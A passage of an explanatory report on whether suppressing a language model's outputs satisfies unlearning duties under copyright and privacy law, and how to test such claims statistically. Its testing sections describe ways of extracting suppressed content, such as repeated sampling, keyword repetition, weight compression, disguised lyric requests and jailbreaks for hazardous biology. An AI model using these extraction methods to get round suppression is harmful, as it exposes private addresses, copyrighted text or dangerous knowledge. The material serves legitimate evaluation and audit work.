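OpenAI also relied on the EU exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them automatically. Rightsholders can opt out for commercial uses. The court accepted that the exception can cover compiling a training set, and that a developer may turn information such as grammatical rules into model parameters. But it found that memorising whole lyrics goes beyond analysis, so the exception didn't cover the copies in the model.

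On responsibility for the outputs, the court left open the possibility that a user who deliberately provokes an infringing output might take control from the provider, though a simple request for a chorus doesn't do that. A provider may therefore have a better defence for its outputs if it suppresses lyrics well enough that users need elaborate jailbreaks to get them.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics both in the model and in outputs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It also ordered OpenAI to pay damages and to disclose how it had used the lyrics and what it had earned from them. A filter could block the lyrics in future outputs, but it would not change the model, so it seems unlikely to satisfy the rest of the order. No later change would cancel the damages for past copying.

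Fine-tuning is harder to judge under the court's test, which was whether the lyrics are "reproducibly contained" in the model. If this means reproducible by any technique, many fine-tuned models would fail, because attacks on the weights can bring suppressed text back. If it means reproducible with an ordinary request, a well-suppressed model might pass.

### What the Suno ruling adds

The same Munich court's judgment against Suno, a music generator, on 31 July 2026 offers some support for the narrower reading. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the court found that Suno had trained its model on songs from GEMA's repertoire and that the model retained copies. A stored work can be an unlawful copy even if users don't see it, provided that a simple, open-ended prompt can retrieve all of it. If this condition is part of the legal definition, successful suppression could mean the model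 no longer contains a copy in the legal sense, even if much of the song could still be recovered from the weights. If the condition only describes how GEMA proved its case, suppression would just make the copy harder to prove.

The court applied EU law even though the training took place in the United States, because European users could reach the service. It also rejected the text-mining exception, particularly because Suno had acquired whole works by scraping platforms such as YouTube. This ruling seems stricter about data collection than the OpenAI ruling. The court ordered Suno to stop and to disclose documents about its use of the songs and its revenue.

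Neither judgment was final when these accounts appeared. Meese thought it very likely that OpenAI would appeal, and Suno said it would. According to Mondaq, BMG and Warner announced a licence with Suno for future use of their music shortly after the ruling. A licence can settle a copyright dispute without requiring unlearning.

Output that reproduces song lyrics is much stronger evidence of what the weights contain than output that gives Hale's address. A model won't produce several verses of a particular song by accident, whereas a model whose weights contain only her street has a one in thirty chance of producing the right house number. A refusal doesn't show that the weights contain no copy, as the extraction of books from commercial systems demonstrated. A songwriter who gets only refusals may therefore have a valid claim but no way to prove it without access to the model itself.

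### Why the High Court in London found no copy

On 4 November 2025, a week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London reached the opposite result in Getty Images v Stability AI. It rejected the picture agency's argument that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" of its photographs. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains the judge's reasoning.

The judge accepted that a copy can be intangible, for example in cloud storage, so the weights' intangible form didn't rule them out. But an article can't be an infringing copy if it has never contained a copy. In an earlier case, a memory chip counted as an infringing copy only while it held the copied data. The judge found that training had involved copying Getty's pictures but the finished weights had never stored them.

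The evidence showed that the training set took up about 220 terabytes and the weights 3.44 gigabytes, roughly 64,000 times less. The model therefore can't have stored every picture, though it could still have stored some. The judge acknowledged that models can memorise some material, such as watermarks that appear on many training images, but Getty had neither alleged nor proved that the model had memorised any of its copyrighted works.

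Taylor Wessing considers the London and Munich approaches comparable and attributes the different results to evidence, since GEMA had lyrics from the chatbot and Getty had no equivalent. According to the commentary on Mondaq, the courts differed over what counts as a copy. Both views have some merit. Better evidence would have helped Getty, but the London judge also distinguished learning statistical patterns from storing works, which the Munich court considered irrelevant once the chatbot had reproduced the lyrics.

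If a later claimant proved in an English court that a model had memorised a work, the memory-chip reasoning would favour removing the work from the weights. The weights would then presumably stop being an infringing copy, whereas an output filter would leave the copy in them.

### A case about answers

The first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union is mainly about outputs. Like Company, which runs Hungarian websites, complains that Google's Gemini chatbot used its news articles between June 2023 and May 2024. Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his view on 3 November 2026.

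The Hungarian court asked about both Gemini's training and its answers. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) treats the questions about training as hypothetical, since nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. The Advocate General discusses them anyway, but warns that some of his views are provisional. According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, he thinks the text-mining exception generally permits training on protected works, unless rightsholders opt out and subject to the facts of each case.

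The answers matter more than the weights in this dispute because Gemini can retrieve an article from the web when someone asks about the news. The article's text then reaches the model with the question, so unlearning wouldn't help, even if Google retrained the model without any Hungarian articles.

For copying, Szpunar would look at how the chatbot obtained the article and how it used it. Bypassing a paywall or another effective barrier counts against the provider, as does an answer that recognisably reuses so much of the article's wording that the user no longer needs the original. A chatbot may report the facts, because publishers own the form of expression and not the news.

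SCL reports that he would hold the provider responsible if the infringing use is part of its business model, or if it has failed to take suitable measures to prevent the use in a credible and effective way. The second test suggests that a provider could meet its duty by controlling the model's answers well, although a filter that fails whenever someone rephrases a question would hardly be credible.

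Szpunar's opinion doesn't bind the court, which has yet to rule. Landauro and Foo (2026), in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, expected a judgment in the coming months and noted that the court follows most of its advisers' opinions. The Munich judges in the OpenAI case had said Like Company's case would clarify the law on training. If the EU court follows his advice to set those questions aside, it may leave open whether weights can contain a copy.

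### The United States

American copyright law leaves more room for arguments about outputs. Assembling a dataset, training a model and generating text may all involve copying, but "fair use" permits some copying without the owner's consent. Bogen and colleagues say that in the most similar earlier cases, courts have allowed intermediate copies, but that courts are less likely to excuse an output that closely resembles the original. They don't address whether the weights are copies.

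In Kadrey v Meta (June 2025), a federal court in California considered authors' claims over the use of their books to train Llama. Meta had trained its models further to stop them from reproducing memorised text, and an expert using adversarial prompts couldn't get more than fifty words and punctuation marks of a book from any model. Taylor Wessing explains that the court treated reproduction of the books as relevant to whether Llama harmed the market for them, and didn't analyse the weights as copies. Successful suppression is therefore useful evidence for the provider in such a case.

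That finding depended on the expert's methods. Other researchers have found that an open Llama model had heavily memorised some books, so a court with different evidence might decide differently. American policy is also unsettled. According to Mondaq, the US administration argued in a 2026 case against OpenAI that training on other people's works is fair use.

Even if the law looks only at outputs, a filter can't follow it exactly. Courts use judgment to decide whether one work is "substantially similar" to another, and Bogen and colleagues point out that no formula captures this. A filter that blocks every picture resembling Spider-Man would also block lawful parodies.

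A retrained reference, meaning a model trained without the claimant's work, may still produce something similar to that work. Bogen and colleagues say it is tempting but incorrect for a developer to argue from this that the work wasn't the cause, because copies or adaptations of it may remain in the training data. A claimant's argument that the work must be the cause if the retrained model produces nothing similar is also flawed, since two models trained on the same data can produce quite different outputs by chance.

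American privacy law raises some of the same problems as the GDPR. California gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, which they can extend to 90. That is enough time to delete a database record, but possibly not to retrain a large model. Regulators may also seek algorithmic disgorgement, which requires a company to delete an entire model built with unlawfully collected data, so filtering the model's outputs would not satisfy the order.

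### Material that nobody may keep

Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case where controlling a model's outputs may not be enough. Many countries make it a crime to possess such images, so a developer that finds them in its training data has a legal problem even if it never releases a model. Bogen and colleagues say that removing illegal material like this may be necessary but not sufficient, so the developer would need output controls as well.

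It is less clear whether weights trained on such images count as an illegal copy. The Munich court's approach suggests they might if the model can reproduce a particular image. A developer would take a serious risk by relying on the London court's distinction between patterns and copies.

Filtering can also require someone to hold the material being blocked. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Facebook, which asked people to upload intimate pictures of themselves so it could recognise and block those pictures elsewhere on the platform. A developer can't lawfully build a filter from images it has no right to keep.

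### Which duties suppression can satisfy

The table groups the duties by what a court or regulator would examine. A pending appeal could change the copyright entry for Germany, and a pending judgment could change the one for chatbot answers in the EU.

| Duty | Object judged | Can suppression satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Erase a person's record from the training data (GDPR) | The stored data | No |
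| Show that a model is anonymous (GDPR) | The weights and the answers | Not with a filter alone; changes to the weights count only if extraction also becomes insignificantly likely |
| Keep use of a system outside the GDPR (French guidance) | The whole system under attack | Sometimes, if the measures are robust and the provider has tested them |
| Respond to a request for erasure from a model (French guidance) | The model, with harm weighed against cost | Yes, with a robust filter, if retraining would be disproportionate |
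| Stop copying song lyrics (Munich rulings) | The weights and the answers | For the answers, yes; for the weights, probably not with a filter, and uncertain with fine-tuning |
| Avoid dealing in an infringing copy (High Court, London) | Whether the weights contain a copy | There was no proven copy to suppress in Getty's case; if there were one, a filter would leave it in place |
| Respect press publishers' rights in chatbot answers (Szpunar's advice) | The answers and the provider's preventive measures | Yes, if the measures are credible and effective |
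| Avoid copyright infringement (United States) | Copying during training and in outputs | It helps with outputs and as evidence on market harm, but doesn't undo copying during training |
| Delete a model built on unlawfully collected data (regulator's order) | The model | No |
| Not possess illegal images | The stored images, and possibly the weights | No for the stored images; doubtful for the weights |

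## How should a claim of output-level unlearning be tested?

A provider that relies on suppression has to show a regulator, or Marta Hale, that it works. *Unlearning Imperative* (Kang, Bui and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work published up to July 2025, found no widely accepted standard for measuring or verifying unlearning in language models. Most papers report benchmark scores instead, and a good score can mean several different things.

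### What the usual scores measure

TOFU compares an unlearned model with a retrained reference. For each question in the forget set, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 paraphrase the correct answer and write five false answers in the same style. One true paraphrase gives an invented author's main genre as historical fiction, and a false version gives it as romance. They then calculate

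truth ratio = average probability of the false answers / probability of the true paraphrase,

with each probability adjusted for length. If the true paraphrase has a probability of 0.6 and the false answers average 0.1, the ratio is 0.17. If the model can't tell true from false, the ratio is about 1. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because training on one exact wording can inflate its probability.

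They calculate this ratio for every forget question on both models and compare the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Its p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. TOFU calls the p-value "forget quality", and a value below 0.05 means the two models are distinguishable. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached 0.05 when forgetting 1% of the authors. Researchers still use the score, for example in *TULIP* (2026).

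A high p-value is weak evidence if there are few questions. TOFU's 1% forget set covers two fictional authors, with 40 questions between them. With 40 questions, the gap has to exceed about 0.30 before the test detects a difference at the 5% level. With 400, a gap of 0.10 is enough. A method can therefore pass on 40 questions with a gap from the reference three times as large as the 400-question test would allow.

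The score also depends on which wording of the true answer the tester uses. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) applied gradient ascent to a Llama 3.1 model and reported forget quality as a base-10 logarithm, so that zero is perfect. With paraphrased answers, forget quality rose from −20.73 to −5.03, although the model still gave some of the forgotten answers word for word. With the original answers, it dropped to −31.05. The model still clearly fails TOFU's test at −5.03, which is a p-value of about 0.00001, but it would be a mistake to treat the rise as progress.

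MUSE includes a membership-inference test, which checks whether an outsider could tell that a text was in the training data. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, score each passage by its least probable tokens, since text that a model has trained on usually contains fewer surprises for it. They compare articles from the forget set with similar articles that the model never saw. The result is an AUC, which is 0.5 if the scores don't separate the two groups and close to 0 or 1 if they separate them almost perfectly. Then

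privacy leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model.

On news articles, the retrained model's AUC was 0.47. The original model's was close to 0, which gives a leakage of about −100%. Gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set gave +108%, or an AUC of about 0.98. It had made the forgotten articles so improbable that an outsider could identify them as easily as with the original model. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that this kind of test can vary a lot with the choice of articles, so a single run isn't enough.

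Both scores use token probabilities, and they describe the model alone. A filter that checks finished answers has no effect on them.

### How a refusal can beat the reference

Word overlap is easier to apply to a complete system because it needs only text. One common version, ROUGE-L recall, is the share of the true answer's words that appear in the reply in the same order. Suppose the true answer is the seven-word sentence "Marta Hale lives at 14 Alder Lane."

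| Reply | Overlap | Does it reveal the address? |
|---|---|---|
| Marta Hale lives at 14 Alder Lane | 100% | Yes |
| Marta Hale lives at 22 Mill Road | 57% | No |
| Number fourteen, on the lane named after the alder tree | 14% | Yes |
| I can't help with that | 0% | No |

A model retrained without Hale's page might give the second reply. If lower scores are better, a blanket refusal easily beats that reply, and so does the third reply, which discloses the full address.

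MUSE's results for news articles show a similar pattern. The first two columns of scores measure overlap on the forget set, where lower is supposedly better, and the last column measures overlap on retained articles.

| Model | Reciting forgotten articles | Answering questions about them | Privacy leakage | Answering questions about retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
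| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4% | 0.0 |
| NPO, held close to the original on retained text | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 45.4 |

Gradient ascent scores better than the retrained reference on both forget measures and narrowly misses the 5% limit for privacy leakage, but the resulting model can't answer any questions about the articles it should have kept.

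Yoon and colleagues object to refusals because refusals push overlap towards zero while moving the system away from the retrained reference. This objection applies only to a provider that has promised answers like those of a retrained model. For such a provider, the target for reciting articles is 20.8, not zero.

A test could use FADE, the score that Cho and colleagues propose. They sample 100 answers to each question from both the unlearned model and the retrained model, compare how probable those answers are under the two models, and add up the differences in both directions. A refusal that the retrained model would almost never give counts heavily against the unlearned model. By this measure, several methods that improved forget quality ended up further from the retrained model than the original model had been. But FADE requires token probabilities and a retrained model, and few providers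 will have the retrained model.

WMDP is scored by question accuracy, which measures only how often the model picks the letter of the correct answer. The benchmark's creators warned that relying on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety, but Thaker, Hu and colleagues found several papers that did so.

### A test procedure

A test of output-level unlearning should start from the harm and cover everything that reaches the user:

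1. State the access level and the harm. Before testing, decide what counts as a disclosure and how often the system may produce one.
2. Test the system that customers use, with its filters, system prompt, search tools and compressed weights. A good result for the model alone says little about the service, and vice versa.
3. Vary the form and the language. Ask directly and indirectly, offer options, use nicknames, put two people in one question, and translate.
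4. Sample each question many times, at the most permissive settings that customers can choose.
5. Record every output the API exposes, including token probabilities, warning labels, source links and any displayed reasoning. A refusal that links to the page with Hale's address is a disclosure.
6. Let skilled testers adapt their questions to earlier replies, and report how much time and money they had.
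7. Measure what the system has lost on questions it should still answer.
8. Repeat the tests after each update to the model or its filters, because further training or compression can bring answers back.

The people who build the defence shouldn't see the final test questions. Thaker, Hu and colleagues point out that many benchmarks have no hidden test questions, so developers fit their methods to the test. A filter tuned on 300 questions about Hale might block all of them but miss a new one.

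TOFU's approach is worth copying for the seventh step. Maini and colleagues test with questions increasingly distant from the forgotten material, first about other invented authors, then real authors, then general facts. They combine nine scores with a harmonic mean, which a single bad score pulls down sharply. If eight scores are 0.8 and one is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.72 but the harmonic mean is 0.30. For Hale, the nearest questions would be about her neighbours and public buildings on Alder Lane.

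Losses can also build up over many requests. Lee and colleagues had a model unlearn four batches of news one after another, and its usefulness tended to fall with each batch. A provider that measures the damage from each request separately may approve a hundred requests whose small losses together ruin the service.

Testers also have to decide whether each reply is a disclosure. Word overlap is a poor measure of this, as the alder tree example shows. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* that a model's answer that Azkaban holds "wizards and witches who have committed crimes" gets an overlap score of only 0.12 against "magical criminals". They use a language model as the judge, as do Reisizadeh and colleagues in some of their tests. A language model handles paraphrase better but also makes mistakes, so people should check a sample of its decisions.

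### Asking indirectly

The benchmark by Qian and colleagues shows why the form of a question deserves its own step. They used six patterns from logic to turn single facts into questions that require the model to combine two or more pieces of information. Where an ordinary question might ask for Louis Joseph's citizenship, which was French, an indirect one asks on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France.

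They tested six unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and two Qwen3 models (14 and 32 billion). The table gives results for two of the methods on Llama and illustrates each pattern with an invented question about Hale. The score is the percentage of the original accuracy that unlearning removed, so higher is better.

| Pattern | Question about Hale | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | Where does Hale live? | 71.9 | 22.0 |
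| Chain of facts | Which school is nearest to Hale's house? | 60.6 | 33.0 |
| Rule applied to a case | Alder Lane's bins go out on Friday and Mill Road's on Monday. When do Hale's go out? | 63.0 | 6.8 |
| Another name for the same person | Where does the tennis club's treasurer live? | 59.9 | 81.6 |
| Two conditions at once | Which club member lives on Alder Lane? | 44.3 | 87.9 |
| Elimination | Which of the club's three officers doesn't live on Mill Road? | 31.4 | 81.3 |
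| Reasoning backwards | No home on Alder Lane has a garage. Could a house with a garage be Hale's? | 26.8 | 10.6 |

NPO does best on the plain question, the kind most benchmarks use, and loses more than half its effect on the last two patterns. RMU's results are almost the opposite on some patterns. A provider therefore can't pick one difficult pattern and assume the others are easier.

The researchers then took questions that unlearning had successfully blocked and tried to recover the answers. After NPO unlearning on Llama, repeated sampling recovered 49% of the single facts and 59% of the indirect answers, and repeating key words in the prompt recovered 31% and 34%. An API customer could try both techniques. Compressing the weights recovered over 80% of each, but only the provider can do that. A newer method, PALU, let at most 13% of the answers be recovered from the same model, but it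 halved the model's score on a general reasoning test.

These recovery rates need a baseline for guessing, which the benchmark doesn't supply. For example, ten random guesses among the seven continents have a 79% chance of including the right one. The benchmark also covers only English factual knowledge and open models. Qian and colleagues didn't test a commercial API, so a provider can use the results to choose which questions to include, but not to estimate how often its own system would leak.

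### What it means to find no leaks

Suppose the company asks its system for Hale's address 300 times and never gets it. The true leak rate could still be about 1%. If p is the probability of a leak in each reply, the chance of seeing none in n independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 300, the upper limit is 0.99%. The limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 replies with no leaks. If one of the 300 replies leaks, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

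*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) proposes this bound, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, for testing unlearned models. It also gives a bound for partial disclosures, where each reply gets a score between 0 and 1. This second bound is much looser because it holds for every possible cut-off at once. With 300 replies and none above the cut-off, it allows a rate of up to 7.1%. A tester who decides in advance what counts as a disclosure can use the tighter Clopper–Pearson bound.

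The 0.99% limit applies to one prompt at one setting, and only if the replies are independent. If the API stores its first answer and returns it 300 times, the tester has only one observation. If the judge misses a fifth of all disclosures, the limit rises to about 1.2%. If the tester wants 95% confidence that the limits for 20 different prompts all hold, with 300 clean replies to each prompt, the limit for each rises to about 2%.

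Asking 300 different questions once each instead puts an upper limit on the average leak rate over the kind of questions the tester sampled. Suppose one wording in 200 gets past the filter and then reveals the address half the time. The average leak rate is 0.25%, and a test with 300 random wordings has a 47% chance of finding nothing. But someone who discovers a wording that works will get the address on about half of their tries.

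No formula of this kind covers adaptive testers, because their questions aren't a random sample. Any leak they find shows that the system leaks, but if they find none, the company learns only that these testers failed in the time they had. That result is useful, but the company can't use it to estimate a percentage.

### How much an auditor needs to see

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more access than an adversary who can only send queries. With query access alone, auditors may miss failures and struggle to explain the ones they find. With the weights, activations and gradients, they can run stronger attacks, study how the model works and fine-tune it. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documentation, training data and the results of the company's own tests, which would help them decide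 where to look.

Token probabilities are useful to an auditor even if customers will only ever see text, because the auditor has less time than all the customers together. To show from text alone that the system gives Hale's address in fewer than one in a million replies, an auditor would need about three million replies without it. With token probabilities, the auditor can directly calculate the chance of a particular wording of the address. This is a minimum leak rate for the model, since other wordings would add to it, so it can reveal a problem quickly but can't prove that there is none.

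But deeper access is costly and may expose the weights. The company has to build tools, supervise visitors and provide computing power, and every extra person or machine with access is another target for a thief. Casper and colleagues acknowledge the risks and discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as letting auditors work in a secure environment.

Intermediate access would often be enough to test a claim about outputs. The auditor could query the system with the filters on and off, read token probabilities, and inspect the filters' rules and error logs without receiving a copy of the weights. Comparing the results would show how much protection would be lost if someone bypassed the filters. Attacks on the weights add a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might extract, but they are harder to justify when the information to be unlearned is one address than when it could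 help someone start an epidemic.

Maini and colleagues cite work by Thudi and others showing that in some situations nobody can verify unlearning, even with complete access and a record of the whole training run.

### Hale's address

For a hosted chatbot that has memorised Hale's address, one correct answer to the wrong person completes the harm. The company should therefore set a limit on the chance of any disclosure over a whole period, and work back to a rate per reply. If people ask N questions about her and the company accepts a total risk of r, the rate can be at most

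p = 1 − (1 − r)^(1/N), which is close to r/N.

Suppose people ask 1,000 such questions in a year, most of them from one persistent former partner, and the company accepts a 1% risk of any leak in that time. The leak rate then has to stay below one in 100,000, and confirming that by sampling takes about 300,000 clean replies. If the company could limit all users combined to 50 questions about Hale, 15,000 clean replies would be enough. That limit is hard to enforce, because a former partner can open several accounts and a filter can't count questions it doesn't recognise.

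A model retrained without her page might fail this test, because even a random guess among the lane's thirty house numbers is right far more often than the limit allows. To pass, the system must decline to guess, preferably under a general rule about private addresses.

The testers should also check whether the system confirms a suspicion. They could ask 300 times whether she lives at number 14 and 300 times whether she lives at number 9, then compare how often it says yes. If it says yes about half the time, a difference of more than about 8 percentage points between the two is unlikely to be chance. They should repeat this with several other house numbers, in case the system favours some numbers regardless of where she lives.

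### Song lyrics

A service that has memorised song lyrics does more harm the more of the text it reproduces. Four words from a chorus are rarely a problem, but a reply containing all the verses can replace the original. The test should therefore measure the length of the reproduced text. Word overlap is more suitable here than it was for Hale, because the songwriter wants to protect the exact wording.

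The limit has to apply to all the text one user can collect. If each reply may contain up to 15 words, a user can assemble a 240-word song in 16 requests. The company might instead decide that nobody should be able to recover more than 5% of a song, or 12 words, in a conversation. Testers would supply the opening line, ask for the next one, retry after refusals, and ask for the lyrics in disguised forms, such as with a number between words. They would then combine the pieces and count the words they had recovered.

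Isolated failures matter less than in Hale's case, so the company can decide how many it will accept on average. If it receives 100,000 requests for lyrics a month and will accept ten responses that exceed the limit, the failure rate can be one in 10,000. Checking this takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure, using songs drawn at random from the catalogue, plus extra tests of the most famous songs, which the model has probably memorised best. A rightsholder doesn't have to agree to such an allowance, and no test of outputs can resolve a legal claim about a copy in the weights.

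The company should also count how many legitimate requests it refuses. A user should still be able to find out what a song is about, identify it from a short phrase, or write a parody.

### Hazardous biological knowledge

For a service that suppresses dangerous biology knowledge, a single correct answer may be harmless and is often available in a textbook. The danger is that a user could obtain everything needed for a harmful project. Testers should therefore evaluate complete tasks as well as separate questions.

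A multiple-choice score must be adjusted for guessing. If a model knows a share g of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, its accuracy is g + (1 − g)/4. An accuracy of 64% implies that it knows 52% of the answers, and an accuracy of 30% implies that it knows about 7%. The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions, as *TULIP* notes, so the 30% figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The share known could therefore be from 3% to 10%.

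Suppose a project requires ten correct answers, and each reply to the relevant question is right with probability q, independently of the others. A user who can't recognise mistakes and asks once for each answer succeeds with probability q¹⁰. Even if q is 30%, that is about six in a million. But a user who can recognise a correct answer, and who tries ten times for each, succeeds with probability

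[1 − (1 − q)¹⁰]¹⁰,

which is 75%. To keep this user's chance below 1%, q has to be below about 9%. For a user who makes 100 attempts at each answer, it has to be below 1%.

Dangerous biology needs at least as much testing as Hale's address, even though these rates are far higher than the one in 100,000 for the address. The calculation treats failures as independent, but a jailbreak that works for one question may work for all ten. In that case, the company should limit the chance that anyone finds such a jailbreak, and for a possible epidemic it would want that chance to be much lower than 1%.

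Skilled testers should therefore spend weeks on long conversations with the full system, and experts should grade how much each attempt would have helped an attacker. A comparison group with only textbooks and a search engine would show how much the service adds. The company can keep the tasks and results confidential, and use harmless substitutes where a full test would produce dangerous instructions. It should also ask the system ordinary virology questions to check whether the suppression has gone too far, since students and doctors will be the first to notice if it has.
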